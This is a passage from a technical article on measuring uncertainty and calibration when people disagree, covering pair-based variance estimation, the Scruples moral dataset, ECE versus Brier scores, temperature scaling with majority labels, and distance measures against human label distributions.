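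These guarantees cover groups of acts that the model treats alike, but they do not identify which acts in a group have the large errors. For questions with two possible answers, Johnson and colleagues also show how to correct the error limits of a badly calibrated model, using a separate set of acts with two answers each.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of things such as trucks and deer, each labelled by at least 50 people. The task was to predict what fraction of people would choose each label. The best model trained on pairs predicted that its average squared error would be 0.054, and it was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, which measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, predicted 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. Both named the object correctly 94.9 percent of the time.

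Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by adding extra categories and scrambling the middle of each picture. The pair-trained model's predicted error rose to 0.153, close to the true 0.150. The ensemble's true error also rose, to 0.148, but its predicted error stayed at 0.014. The eight networks had learned to make similar mistakes, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

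When the pair-trained models overfitted the small dataset, some values of V came out negative, which is impossible for a variance. The researchers had to add a penalty during training to discourage negative values.

Telling a chatbot that one person said "wrong" and measuring how far its prediction moves may not be a reliable substitute for the training. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight language models evidence about a coin, either as a list of 64 tosses or as a summary of how many were heads, and then showed them new tosses. An ideal reasoner would give both forms the weight of 64 observations. Judging by how far the models' predictions moved, they gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 observations and the summary 9 to 151, depending on the model. When the models first wrote out the counts, the weights were much closer to 64, ranging from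 58 to 67. The experiment was about coins rather than opinions, but it suggests that the reaction of a model without that training to one answer may depend on wording as much as on what it has learned.

### More than two answers per act

Two answers per act reveal the mean and variance of s, but not the whole distribution. Suppose one model gives s an equal chance of being 0.4 or 0.8, and another gives it an 80 percent chance of being 0.5 and a 20 percent chance of being 1. Both distributions have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04, so the chance that two people both say "wrong" is 40 percent under either model. The chance that three people all say "wrong" is 28.8 percent under the first model and 30 percent under the second. The aleatoric part given by the entropy formula also differs, at 0.846 bits for the first model and 0.800 for the second.

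Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method from two answers to any number, k. Their models output a second-order distribution, and they call a model higher-order calibrated if the true shares follow that distribution across all the acts for which the model outputs it. For example, if the model outputs "half the time 0.4, half the time 0.8" for a group of acts, it is calibrated on that group when the true share is 0.4 for half of the acts and 0.8 for the other half.

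If a model has this property, its aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over all the acts that receive the same output. Its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence between the true distributions of answers and their mean. The proof makes no assumptions about how the data arise. As with pairs, the guarantee applies to the average over a group, not to any single act.

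Nobody can observe the true shares, so researchers check a weaker property that uses k answers per act. This property approaches full higher-order calibration as k grows, with an error bound proportional to 1/√k, so halving the bound takes four times as many answers. Two answers per act are enough to estimate the aleatoric part of the uncertainty when it is measured by variance, but estimating it with entropy takes more, as the example with three people suggests.

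The approach can repair a model after training. Ahdritz and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier with one label per picture. They then sorted half of the CIFAR-10H pictures into 100 groups, according to the classifier's top choice and how probable it was, and recorded how people's answers varied within each group. On the other half of the pictures, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, and were clearly better when k was above two than when it was two.

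The pictures with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly odd angles and close crops that people found easy to identify. Those with the largest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them. A few looked clear, including one of a cat in someone's arms, but still divided the annotators.

Extra answers cost money, and the number of possible tallies grows with the number of answers and the number of options. Ten people choosing between "wrong" and "not wrong" can produce 11 tallies. With the forum's four main verdicts they can produce 286, and with the ten categories of CIFAR-10H they can produce 92,378. Some outcomes cannot be repeated at all. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health, which turns out only one way.

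Moral opinions can be collected repeatedly, but the answers must also be independent. Suppose that s is 0.6 for every act, and that the second person copies the first person's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently. Both will say "wrong" in 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 48 percent of cases, instead of the 36 percent expected if they always answered independently. A model trained on these pairs would give a variance of 0.12, even if it correctly predicted the 60 to 40 split. Asking the same person twice would cause a similar problem, since most people would repeat their first answer.

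### Scruples, an early moral dataset

One of the first uses of this distinction in language processing was in modeling moral judgments. For *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected 32,766 stories from r/AmItheAsshole, with 626,714 verdicts on who was in the wrong. They pointed out that an ordinary classifier's output of 0.5 could mean either a 50 percent chance that everyone would pick a given verdict or certainty that half of people would. They wanted a model that could represent certainty that people disagree.

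Their solution was to change the last layer of the network. An ordinary classifier turns its final scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Lourie and colleagues' version, a Dirichlet-multinomial layer, outputs a positive number for each verdict, and these numbers describe a second-order distribution. With two verdicts, the outputs might be 6 for "wrong" and 4 for "not wrong". The predicted share is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, and the total of 10 determines how concentrated the distribution is around it:

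variance of s = ŝ × (1 − ŝ) / (total + 1)

Outputs of 6 and 4 give a variance of 0.022. Outputs of 600 and 400 give the same predicted share with a variance of 0.0002, which is close to Model D's. As the total approaches 0, the variance approaches Model U's 0.24. However, with two verdicts, the layer cannot express a belief such as "probably near 0.2 or near 0.8, but not in between".

Training uses the full count of verdicts on each story. As with one answer per act, a story with only one verdict provides information about ŝ but not about the total, because the probability of a single answer depends only on ŝ. The stories had a median of eight verdicts, so most of them provided information about the spread. Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that replied directly to the post, partly to make the verdicts more independent, although commenters could still have read one another's replies.

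The new layer improved predictions of how verdicts were distributed. RoBERTa, the better of the two language models tested, had a cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) of 1.046 on the test stories with an ordinary layer and 1.030 with the new one. The researchers estimated that the best possible score was 0.742. But the improvement may have come from training on all the verdicts instead of only the most common one. On a separate set of stories, an ordinary layer trained on the observed shares of verdicts scored 1.027, the same as the new layer.

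These scores depend on ŝ, and they do not show whether the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate. Lourie and colleagues could have tested this by checking whether predictions with a large reported variance had larger errors, as Johnson and colleagues later did with photographs. Scruples showed how a model can output the two kinds of uncertainty separately, but not that the separation was accurate for moral judgments.

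### Checking the reported uncertainty: work from 2026

Several papers from 2026 study how to test whether a model's second-order distribution can be trusted. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure the error from two answers per item, and how much data this takes. Suppose that, for a large group of acts, a model reports that the share of people answering "wrong" is 0.6, with a variance of 0. This implies that two people judging the same act will both say "wrong" 36 percent of the time. If 60 percent of individual answers are "wrong" but both people say so in 45 percent of pairs, the model has the share right and the variance wrong. The corrected variance is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09.

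A real model may give a slightly different output for every act, which leaves no group of acts with the same output to average over. Ahdritz and colleagues sorted similar outputs into bins. Ciosek and colleagues instead add a little random noise to the outputs and fit a smooth curve. The error in their estimate falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of acts, and they prove that no method can do much better in the same setting. Their correction has a similar guarantee, but only for the model with noise added and for questions with two answers.

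*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration that needs only one answer per item. It takes all the cases where a model reports the same second-order distribution and checks whether the frequency of an outcome equals that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which lets errors cancel out between cases with the same mean but different spreads. However, it cannot show that a reported spread is correct. If 60 percent of answers are "wrong", Model D and Model U both pass, whether the groups are really divided or unanimous. The test does not replace the similarly named one that uses pairs.

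Lail applied the distinction to deciding where to spend money on expert opinions when a language model does most of the judging. His method treats the language model's prediction as a certain number of human answers. If a prediction of 0.6 is worth five answers, it counts as three people saying "wrong" and two saying "not wrong". If four of ten real people then say "wrong", the new estimate is 7/15, or about 0.47. A statistical model learns from existing answers how much each prediction should count.

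Lail first tested this on 500 three-sided dice with known probabilities. A language model had to predict the rolls from descriptions of varying detail. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the die. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the unpredictability. As the number of rolls increased, the average epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the average aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87.

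Lail then used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs like those in Baan and colleagues' study, with 100 human answers each. Getting extra answers for the tenth of items with the highest epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the tenth with the highest total uncertainty. People disagreed about many of the items in the second group, and more answers could not change that. But choosing the items with the fewest answers so far removed 14.3 units, which is about as good and much simpler. The language model was about equally unfamiliar with all the items, so the method's estimates of epistemic uncertainty depended mostly on how many answers each item had. Lail writes that a decisive test would need data where familiarity varies.

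### Knowing the share leaves the moral question open

All of these methods measure uncertainty about s, and none of them produces a credence c in the claim W that the act is wrong. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that the millionaire's secrecy was wrong and knows that s is 0.60. Because it already knows s, learning one commenter's answer would not change its prediction of the next, so its V is 0. That is the correct value for its uncertainty about s, but V would also be 0 if its credence in W were 0.05 or 0.50.

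Researchers could not get around this by applying pair prediction to W itself. The method needs two independent outcomes that could differ, but an act is not wrong on one draw and permissible on the next. If someone revealed the correct moral answer, a second look would give the same answer. The formula would therefore always return c × (1 − c), all of it epistemic, which is 0.24 for a credence of 0.6. The researchers would already need to know c to use the formula.

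The exception is again when "wrong" means "judged wrong by most of this group", because the second-order distribution then determines c. Model D's credence would be 1 and Model U's would be 0.6, although both predict the same share.

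## What calibration scores measure when people disagree

Calibration scores compare a model's probabilities with outcomes, so the meaning of a good score depends on which outcome researchers choose.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Let p be the probability a model gives to some event, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Calibration then means that, for every value of p:

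P(o = 1, given that the model said p) = p

Models rarely give exactly the same probability twice, so researchers sort cases into groups, or bins, with similar probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between probability and frequency, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = the sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |frequency of the event in bin − average p in bin|

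The Brier score does not need bins. It is the average squared difference between probability and outcome:

Brier score = the average of (p − o)²

Lower is better for both. Here is an invented example with 200 cases in two bins:

| Probability given | Cases | Event happens in | Gap | Average of (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, and the Brier score is 0.19.

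A model can get a perfect ECE without telling cases apart. The event happened in 125 of the 200 cases, so a model that predicted 0.625 every time would have an ECE of 0. Its Brier score would be 0.234, which is worse than 0.19. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give the example of a model that predicts 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half, when every event has a probability of 0.5. The model is always off by 0.25, but if all the cases go into one bin, the measured error is 0.

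The Brier score avoids these problems. If an event has probability q, the expected score for answering p is:

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The second part does not depend on p, so the best answer is always q. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

For questions with several possible answers, researchers usually apply ECE to the model's top answer, treating the probability of that answer as the model's confidence that it is correct. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the outcome for all the answers. It can also use the shares of people who gave each answer in place of a single outcome.

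### Three outcomes to score against

When a model gives a probability that an act is wrong, it could be the probability that the act really is wrong, that most annotators say so, or that a randomly chosen person says so. Suppose 60 percent of people would call each of 100 acts wrong, and each act has so many annotators that the majority label is always "wrong". Suppose also that 80 of the acts really are wrong, and that a model gives a probability of 0.6 for each of the 100.

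| Outcome | What the score tests | Happens in | ECE | Brier score | Best answer for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act is wrong | Credence | 80 acts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| The majority label is "wrong" | Forecast of the majority label | 100 acts | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1 |
| A random person says "wrong" | Predicted share | about 60 acts | about 0 | about 0.24 | 0.6 |

The model has its worst ECE but its best Brier score against the majority label. The two disagree because the Brier score includes q × (1 − q), the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which is 0 for the majority label and 0.24 for a random person's answer. Brier scores against different outcomes are therefore not comparable.

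An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 against randomly chosen people's answers does not show that the predicted share is right for each act. The same is true of any test that uses one answer per act.

Explanations of calibration often leave unclear which outcome the probability refers to. A typical explanation is that an event with a probability of 70 percent should occur 70 percent of the time. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that the "event" here could be a label appearing in the data or the model's answer matching the label.

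### A perfect prediction of opinion with a poor score

The best-known argument against scoring confidence by the majority label comes from a 2022 paper by Baan and colleagues. The paper uses data from ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs chosen from those on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. For each pair, 100 people read a context and decided whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one pair, the context describes an elderly woman making a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. Thirty-five people said this was correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither.

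Baan and colleagues compared three predictors on about 1,500 pairs: RoBERTa, which they had trained on similar pairs; the same model after temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's confidence; and an "oracle" that reported the share of the 100 annotators who had given each answer.

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores for each answer by one number, the temperature T, before they are converted into probabilities. With two answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. For example, a probability of 0.95 has odds of 19. At T = 2, the odds become √19 ≈ 4.4, so the probability falls to about 0.81. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Researchers normally choose T using data kept out of training. The method leaves accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. *On Calibration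 of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was often the most effective fix despite being the simplest.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean distance from the human distribution | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The distance in the last row is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.

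The oracle reproduces the human answers exactly, yet it has the worst ECE. Its top answer is always the majority answer, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin. Its ECE is therefore 1 minus its average confidence, which means it gets worse as people disagree more. An ECE of 0.25 means that the most popular answer had an average share of about 75 percent.

Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but brought its probabilities only slightly closer to the human distribution. It left fewer pairs with very large errors, but also fewer with almost no error. Before scaling, the model's probabilities were too concentrated compared with the annotators' answers, and afterwards they were on average too spread out.

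To find out how good a realistic predictor could be, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 answers for each pair and used the share of each answer as a prediction. They did this twice and compared how the errors were distributed across pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two distributions differed by only 0.022. The distribution of RoBERTa's errors differed from the first by 0.500, or 0.454 after temperature scaling.

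The researchers chose a temperature of 2.0 because it gave the lowest ECE on the test pairs themselves. The ECE of 0.03 is therefore close to the best the method could achieve. The distance of 0.22 may not be, because they did not choose the temperature to reduce it.

### Whether researchers should stop measuring it

Baan and colleagues hold that a model which predicts the human distribution should count as perfectly calibrated. ECE measured against the majority label fails this requirement, so they conclude that it is unsuitable when people disagree.

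The requirement is reasonable if the model's output is meant to be a predicted share. A forecast of the majority label should be a different number, which depends on the number of annotators. If 60 percent of people would say "wrong", the probability that the majority label will be "wrong" is 0.85 with 25 annotators and 0.98 with 101.

ECE against the majority label is a sound measure of how well a model's confidence forecasts that label. The oracle picked the majority answer every time but was only 75 percent confident on average. As a forecaster of the majority label, it was therefore underconfident by 25 percentage points, which its ECE of 0.25 correctly reflects. A website that removes a comment whenever most of a panel objects to it might want to know how often a model's verdict will match the panel's.

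The paper is more persuasive about the limits of the majority label. Researchers usually present calibration as a test of whether a model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be wrong, which assumes that the majority is right. In the loom example, another hundred people could easily have produced a different majority. The majority can also depend on who answers. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) report in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* that in a dataset about irony, the majority verdict among men differed from the majority verdict among women on 26 percent of the items.

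A good calibration score could make a model's confidence in its moral judgments look better founded than it is. Suppose a model gives a 0.98 probability that the secretive millionaire did wrong, and 60 of 101 annotators agree that he did. The model's answer would be an excellent forecast of the majority label. But 0.98 is far above the 59% of annotators who condemn the secrecy, and the vote alone does not show that 0.98 is a reasonable credence. Researchers can still report calibration to the majority label, as long as they describe it that way and don't present it as evidence that the model is right about morality.

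In 2024, Baan and colleagues took a broader position, describing model confidence and variation in human answers as two readings of the same output. They argued that both matter but that one distribution cannot represent both. For example, if a model spreads its probability evenly over the answers, users cannot tell whether all the answers are plausible or the model has not learned which ones are. They proposed using the output distribution to represent people's answers and estimating the chance of an error separately, perhaps with a second model trained to predict mistakes. They still considered ECE ill-suited to tasks where people disagree.

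They made an exception for datasets in which annotators must apply one prescribed standard instead of giving their own opinions. Such a dataset is supposed to have one correct answer per item, so it is safer to train a model's confidence to match its accuracy. But a shared standard does not guarantee agreement. In the main dataset that Bisharat and colleagues studied, five annotators used a rubric with examples to rate the severity of cyberbullying comments, and all five chose the same level for only 4.1 percent of 9,553 comments.

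### Why fitting to majority labels raises confidence

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but change the outcome that confidence is compared with. For each item, they draw one answer at random from the distribution of human answers and check whether it matches the model's top answer. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. They call the drawn answer the "true label", but it is only an answer that some annotator might give.

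Its main finding concerns the way researchers choose the temperature. They normally minimise the log loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If 60 percent of people call an act wrong, the majority label is "wrong" and the loss is −log p. This keeps falling as p rises towards 1. With randomly drawn answers, the average loss is:

−0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

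This is lowest at p = 0.6. Majority labels therefore reward a model for being certain about acts that divide people.

The same temperature has to serve every item, so it is a compromise. Items on which the model disagrees with the majority push it up, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Contested items on which the model agrees with the majority push it down. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the compromise is lower than the temperature that best fits the full set of answers. For one image classifier, the two temperatures were 2.03 and 3.18. On a question with two answers, the lower temperature would turn a raw probability of 0.99 into 0.91, and the higher one into 0.81.

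They demonstrated the problem with an artificial dataset of points in three clusters. In the two outer clusters, every point's label was certain. In the middle cluster, 70 percent of answers were class 1 and 30 percent were class 2, so the majority label was always class 1. They trained a small network and then applied temperature scaling, using majority labels for both. The scaling lowered ECE against the majority label from 3.25 to 1.11 percent but raised ECE against randomly drawn answers from 6.26 to 9.64 percent.

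The chosen temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. If the clusters were equally large, a network certain of every majority label would be overconfident by 30 percentage points on a third of the data, giving an ECE of 10 percent, which is close to the actual result. Two other standard correction methods had almost the same effect.

### Results on real models

The artificial example is more extreme than the paper's main experiments, which tested two models on each of four benchmarks. In all eight cases, temperature scaling with majority labels reduced ECE against drawn answers, because the original models were so overconfident that even a temperature that was too low helped. Methods that used the annotators' individual answers usually helped much more. The table gives ECE against drawn answers, in percent, for one model per benchmark.

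| Benchmark | No correction | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from all answers | Temperature from one answer per item | Dirichlet-Soft | LS-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 4.16 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 | 8.35 | 9.34 |
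| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 | 3.94 | 5.05 |

Dirichlet-Soft adjusts each answer's score using the scores of all the others, whereas temperature scaling divides every score by the same number. Over the eight cases, its ECE was 55 to 87 percent lower than that of temperature scaling with majority labels. When the more flexible method was also fitted to majority labels, it was generally no better than ordinary temperature scaling, and often slightly worse.

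Setting the temperature with one randomly chosen answer per item worked about as well as using all the answers. A single answer is little evidence of how people divide on that item, but the method estimates only one number and can use thousands of items to do it.

LS-TS needs only majority labels. It estimates how much people disagree from the average probability the model gives to answers other than the majority label. The method worked well in most cases, but for a second model on ISIC 2019 it reduced ECE only from 17.04 to 15.49 percent, because that model's average was much higher than the actual level of disagreement.

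Tao and colleagues simulated the annotators for both skin benchmarks. They generated nine answers per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST from tables of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. The simulated disagreement depends only on the condition, so a textbook melanoma and a borderline one have the same expected split. The skin results are therefore weaker evidence about real disagreement than the results for photographs and sentence pairs, which use real people's answers.

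A lower ECE did not always mean better predictions for individual items. On the photographs, choosing the temperature from all the answers reduced ECE by about two thirds but lowered the Brier score against the human shares only from 0.112 to 0.110. Another method had the lowest ECE, at 0.72 percent, but a worse Brier score of 0.115.

Bisharat and colleagues found a similar limit with cyberbullying. They trained a model on majority labels and measured its Brier score against the annotators' shares:

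| Step | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.294 |
| Temperature scaling with majority labels | 0.182 |
| A 12-number correction fitted to the annotators' shares | 0.144 |
| Retraining on the shares, plus the same correction | 0.137 |

Even a model with perfect knowledge of the population's opinions would score an estimated 0.069, because five annotators are a small sample. Temperature scaling with majority labels thus closed half of the gap that any model could close. As with the single answers in Tao and colleagues' work, the 12-number correction worked almost as well with one label per comment.

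However, the model's uncertainty barely indicated which comments would divide people. Between a contested comment and a clear one, the model was more uncertain about the contested one only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This figure stayed close to chance after the model's probabilities were corrected. The corrections mostly fixed its general overconfidence, which can bring its probabilities closer on average to the share of people who gave each answer without making them better at identifying where people disagree.

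### Calibration to a truth that nobody observes

Matching people's answers is the wrong goal if the question has a correct answer that people can get wrong. For example, whether a skin lesion is malignant does not depend on what dermatologists think. If a model's 0.9 matches the share of dermatologists who would call a lesion malignant, a doctor could still be wrong to read it as a 90 percent chance of cancer.

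Hanada and Futami try to measure calibration to the correct answer using only fallible annotators. Applied to moral judgments, their method would work as follows. As before, let a be the chance that a person says "wrong" when the act is wrong, and b the chance when it is not. If a fraction m of the acts in a bin are really wrong, the share of "wrong" answers in the bin should be a × m + b × (1 − m). Rearranging this gives:

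m = (share of "wrong" answers − b) / (a − b)

For annotators who are quick to condemn, a might be 0.8 and b 0.4. If 60 percent of the answers in a bin are "wrong", then m = (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5. A model that assigned these acts a probability of 0.6 would match people's answers exactly but overestimate the frequency of real wrongs by 0.1. A majority vote does not generally remove this kind of bias. With three such annotators who err independently, a majority would still condemn a permissible act 35 percent of the time.

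Usually a and b are unknown, but with three or more annotators they can be estimated from how often the annotators agree. This requires that annotators err independently once the correct answer is fixed, and that their error rates do not vary with the model's prediction.

Hanada and Futami tested the method on CIFAR-10N, a set of photographs with three human labels each, using a model that classified the photographs as animals or vehicles. They used the dataset's original labels as the correct answers. They corrected the model's probabilities in two ways and measured ECE against both standards.

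| Correction | ECE against annotators' answers | ECE against original labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Fitted to annotators' answers | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| Fitted to estimated correct answers | 0.043 | 0.005 |

Each correction improved calibration against either the annotators' answers or the original labels, and worsened it against the other. A researcher who checked only the annotators' answers would have chosen the version that was worst calibrated to the original labels.

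The photographs had original labels to check the method against, but contested moral questions have none. The independence assumption is also doubtful for people who share a moral tradition. Even if it holds, we cannot tell from the answers alone whether annotators tend to be right. Suppose half of the acts are wrong, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. If instead the other half were wrong, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, people would give exactly the same answers. Hanada and Futami resolve this by assuming that at least one chosen annotator is more likely to say "yes" when the correct answer is yes. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption for photographs of animals and vehicles, but a critic who believes that most people are mistaken about a whole class of acts, such as eating meat, could reject it for moral judgments.

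## What distance from the human distribution measures

Calibration scores pool many cases, so they cannot show how well a model predicts opinion about one particular act. Researchers measure this by comparing the model's probabilities with the human distribution for that act. A close match is called good distributional fit. Researchers can use several distance measures, which can rank the same predictions differently.

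### Five measures on one act

Suppose a large survey asks how wrong the secretive millionaire was. Forty percent of people answer "not wrong", 50 percent "slightly wrong" and 10 percent "seriously wrong". For each answer, let h be the share of people who give it and q the probability a model assigns to it.

- Total variation distance = ½ × the sum of |h − q|
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence = the sum of h × log₂(h / q)
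- Jensen-Shannon divergence = the average of two KL divergences, from people to the midpoint and from the model to the midpoint, where the midpoint is the average of the two distributions
- Wasserstein distance = the least total of (probability moved × steps moved) that turns one distribution into the other
- Entropy difference = entropy of the model's distribution − entropy of the human distribution

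Here are three possible predictions, with the probabilities in the same order as the answers above:

| Prediction | Total variation | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harsh:** 10 / 50 / 40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0 |
| **Polarised:** 40 / 20 / 40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.30 | +0.16 |
| **Lenient:** 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.10 | infinite | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.36 |

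Total variation distance is the largest gap between the model's probability and the human share for any answer or set of answers. The harsh and polarised predictions both have a distance of 0.30, but their errors differ. The polarised prediction puts 60 percent on some degree of wrongness, as people do, and is wrong only about how serious they think the wrong is. It would have fit perfectly if the survey had offered just "wrong" and "not wrong". With two answers, total variation distance and Wasserstein distance both equal |ŝ − s|.

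KL divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, from expecting the model's distribution when the answers come from the human one. It is infinite for the lenient prediction because that prediction gives no probability to an answer that one person in ten chose, even though total variation ranks it best. KL divergence also depends on direction, and swapping h and q in the formula gives the lenient prediction a divergence of only 0.16.

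Some researchers use cross-entropy, which is KL divergence plus the entropy of the human distribution. A perfect prediction about an evenly divided act scores 1 bit, while a prediction of 0.6 for an act that everybody condemns gets a lower and therefore better score, 0.74 bits, despite being off by 40 percentage points. *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (2024) found that cross-entropy can give paradoxical results, and that measures based on absolute or squared differences behave more intuitively when there are two answers. LeWiDi, a competition in which teams predict annotators' disagreements, dropped cross-entropy in its 2025 edition and now uses Manhattan distance, which is twice total variation, and, for rating scales, Wasserstein distance (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025).

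Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and, in bits, never exceeds 1. The abbreviation "JSD" is ambiguous. *Threading the Needle* (2025) uses it for the square root of the divergence defined here, while *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses it for the divergence itself. The harsh prediction would score 0.37 with the square root and 0.14 without it.

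Total variation, KL and Jensen-Shannon ignore the order of the answers. Wasserstein distance takes it into account, which is why the harsh prediction scores twice as badly as the polarised one. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the minimum work needed to reshape one distribution into another. Calculating it requires choosing how far apart the answers are. LeWiDi counts one unit per step, which puts "slightly wrong" equally far from "not wrong" and "seriously wrong". The maximum distance also depends on the scale, so Leonardelli and colleagues warn against comparing scores across datasets.

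Entropy difference compares only how spread out the two distributions are. The harsh prediction gets a perfect score of 0 because it has the same three probabilities as the human distribution, even though it swaps two of them.

### When fit and calibration disagree

In the earlier example of a hundred acts, 60 percent of people would call each act wrong, so the majority label is always "wrong". One model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.60 for every act, and another gives it 0.98.

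| Model's probability | Calibration error against the majority label | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

The models rank in opposite orders in the two columns because each column uses a different target. If researchers measured calibration against a randomly chosen person's answer, the calibration errors would be 0 and 0.38, the same as the distances.

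Using people's individual answers as the target does not always make the two measures agree. Suppose 90 percent of people condemn each act in one half of the set and 30 percent condemn each act in the other half. The last column gives the Brier score against one random person's answer per act.

| Model's probabilities | Calibration error against a random person | Average distance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
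| 0.6 for every act | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

A model that gives 0.6 for every act is perfectly calibrated, because a random person condemns a random act 60 percent of the time. Yet it is 0.3 away from the human distribution on every act. The model that gives 0.8 and 0.4 is less well calibrated but much closer to the human distribution on each act.

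Calibration is measured across a group of items, while fit can be measured on a single item. A model that fits the human distribution on every item is automatically calibrated to a random person's answer, but a calibrated model may not fit the distribution on any item. Baan and colleagues prefer distances partly because researchers can examine them one prediction at a time. However, measuring fit requires several people's answers to each item, while measuring calibration requires only one.

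### The error that comes from having few annotators

Both examples assume that researchers know the population shares exactly. In practice they estimate the shares from a sample, and the sample's error becomes part of the measured distance. If s is 0.6 and a model predicts exactly 0.6, its average distance from the annotators' answers is:

| Annotators | Average distance of a perfect prediction |
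|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

With ten annotators, a distance of 0.12 is therefore consistent with a perfect model. The sampling error is smaller when more people agree. If 95 percent of people condemn an act, ten annotators produce an average distance of only 0.06, so even a perfect model would appear to do worse on contested acts.

The distance between two groups of humans is a useful baseline for judging a model's distance from humans. In the study of German parliamentary debates, the combined language models' labels had a total variation distance of 0.49 from the human labels, while the distance between two groups of humans averaged 0.45. With broader categories, the distances were 0.32 for the models and 0.19 for the humans, so the models had more room to improve than was apparent from the detailed labels.

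Subtracting x × (1 − x) / (n − 1) from the squared distance, where n is the number of annotators and x is the observed share, removes the sampling error on average. The result can be negative for a single act, so the correction is useful only for averages over many acts.

Small samples make people look more united than they are. If s is 0.6, three annotators are unanimous 28 percent of the time, and the average entropy of their answers is 0.66 bits instead of the true 0.97. A model with the right entropy would then seem too uncertain. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives an approximate formula for the shortfall, (K − 1) / (2n × ln 2) bits, where n is the number of annotators and K is the effective number of answers. In emotion datasets with three annotators and five to ten plausible labels, the shortfall can reach about 1 bit.

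The number of annotators needed for training also depends on the measure. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 answers each, using between 3 and 100 answers per pair. Training on three answers per pair achieved 81 percent of the possible improvement in KL divergence over training on majority labels, but only 51 percent of the possible improvement in the correlation between the model's entropy and people's, which measures whether the model is more uncertain where people disagree more. With 20 answers, the figures were 94 and 89 percent.

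### Why absolute distance can favour false certainty

With one annotator per act, a model can lower its average distance by misreporting the share. If it gives p and the true share is s, the expected distance from one person's answer is:

s × (1 − p) + (1 − s) × p

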